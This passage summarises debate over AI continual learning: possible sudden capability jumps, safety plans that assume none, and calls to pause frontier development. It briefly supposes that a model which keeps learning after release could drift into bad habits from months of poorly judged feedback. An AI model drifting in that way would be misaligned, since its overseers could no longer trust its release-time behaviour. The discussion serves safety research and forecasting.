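A commenter on the essay argued that if language models turn out to be fundamentally inefficient learners, progress will slow for a while, companies will have strong reasons to look for something better, and capabilities could jump when one of them finds it. The commenter noted that a Google DeepMind safety plan assumes there will be no such large jumps.

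Such a jump could be large because the new ability would add to the advantages AI systems already have. An AI system that learned as well as a person could start a job with trillions of words of training, rather than one person's education, and share what it learned among thousands of copies. For this reason, Greenblatt expects that when AI systems fully match people in general learning ability, they will already be far beyond them in most fields.

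Safety research that assumes frozen weights might not carry over to systems that keep learning by changing their weights, and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that this kind of learning may be closer than people commonly assume. Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagree about how much the generally good behavior of current models should reassure anyone about future ones. That behavior is less reassuring if future models keep changing as they work, because a model that behaves well at release could pick up bad habits from months of badly judged feedback.

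AI systems' weak long-run learning might give safety researchers a decade to prepare, or only two years if AI systems speed up research on better learning methods by doing most of it. Lifland and colleagues think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. They call for a pause or a substantial slowdown in frontier development, ideally followed by an international agreement.

Developers would get some warning if long-run learning improved gradually, through better notes and longer training tasks. Fable 5's larger gain from notes fits this pattern, although it comes from one card game. A new learning method might not show up in ordinary benchmark scores, because its first version could start with less knowledge than existing models and still improve much faster on the job. Developers would notice it sooner if they regularly measured how much each new system gains from a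 month of its own experience.
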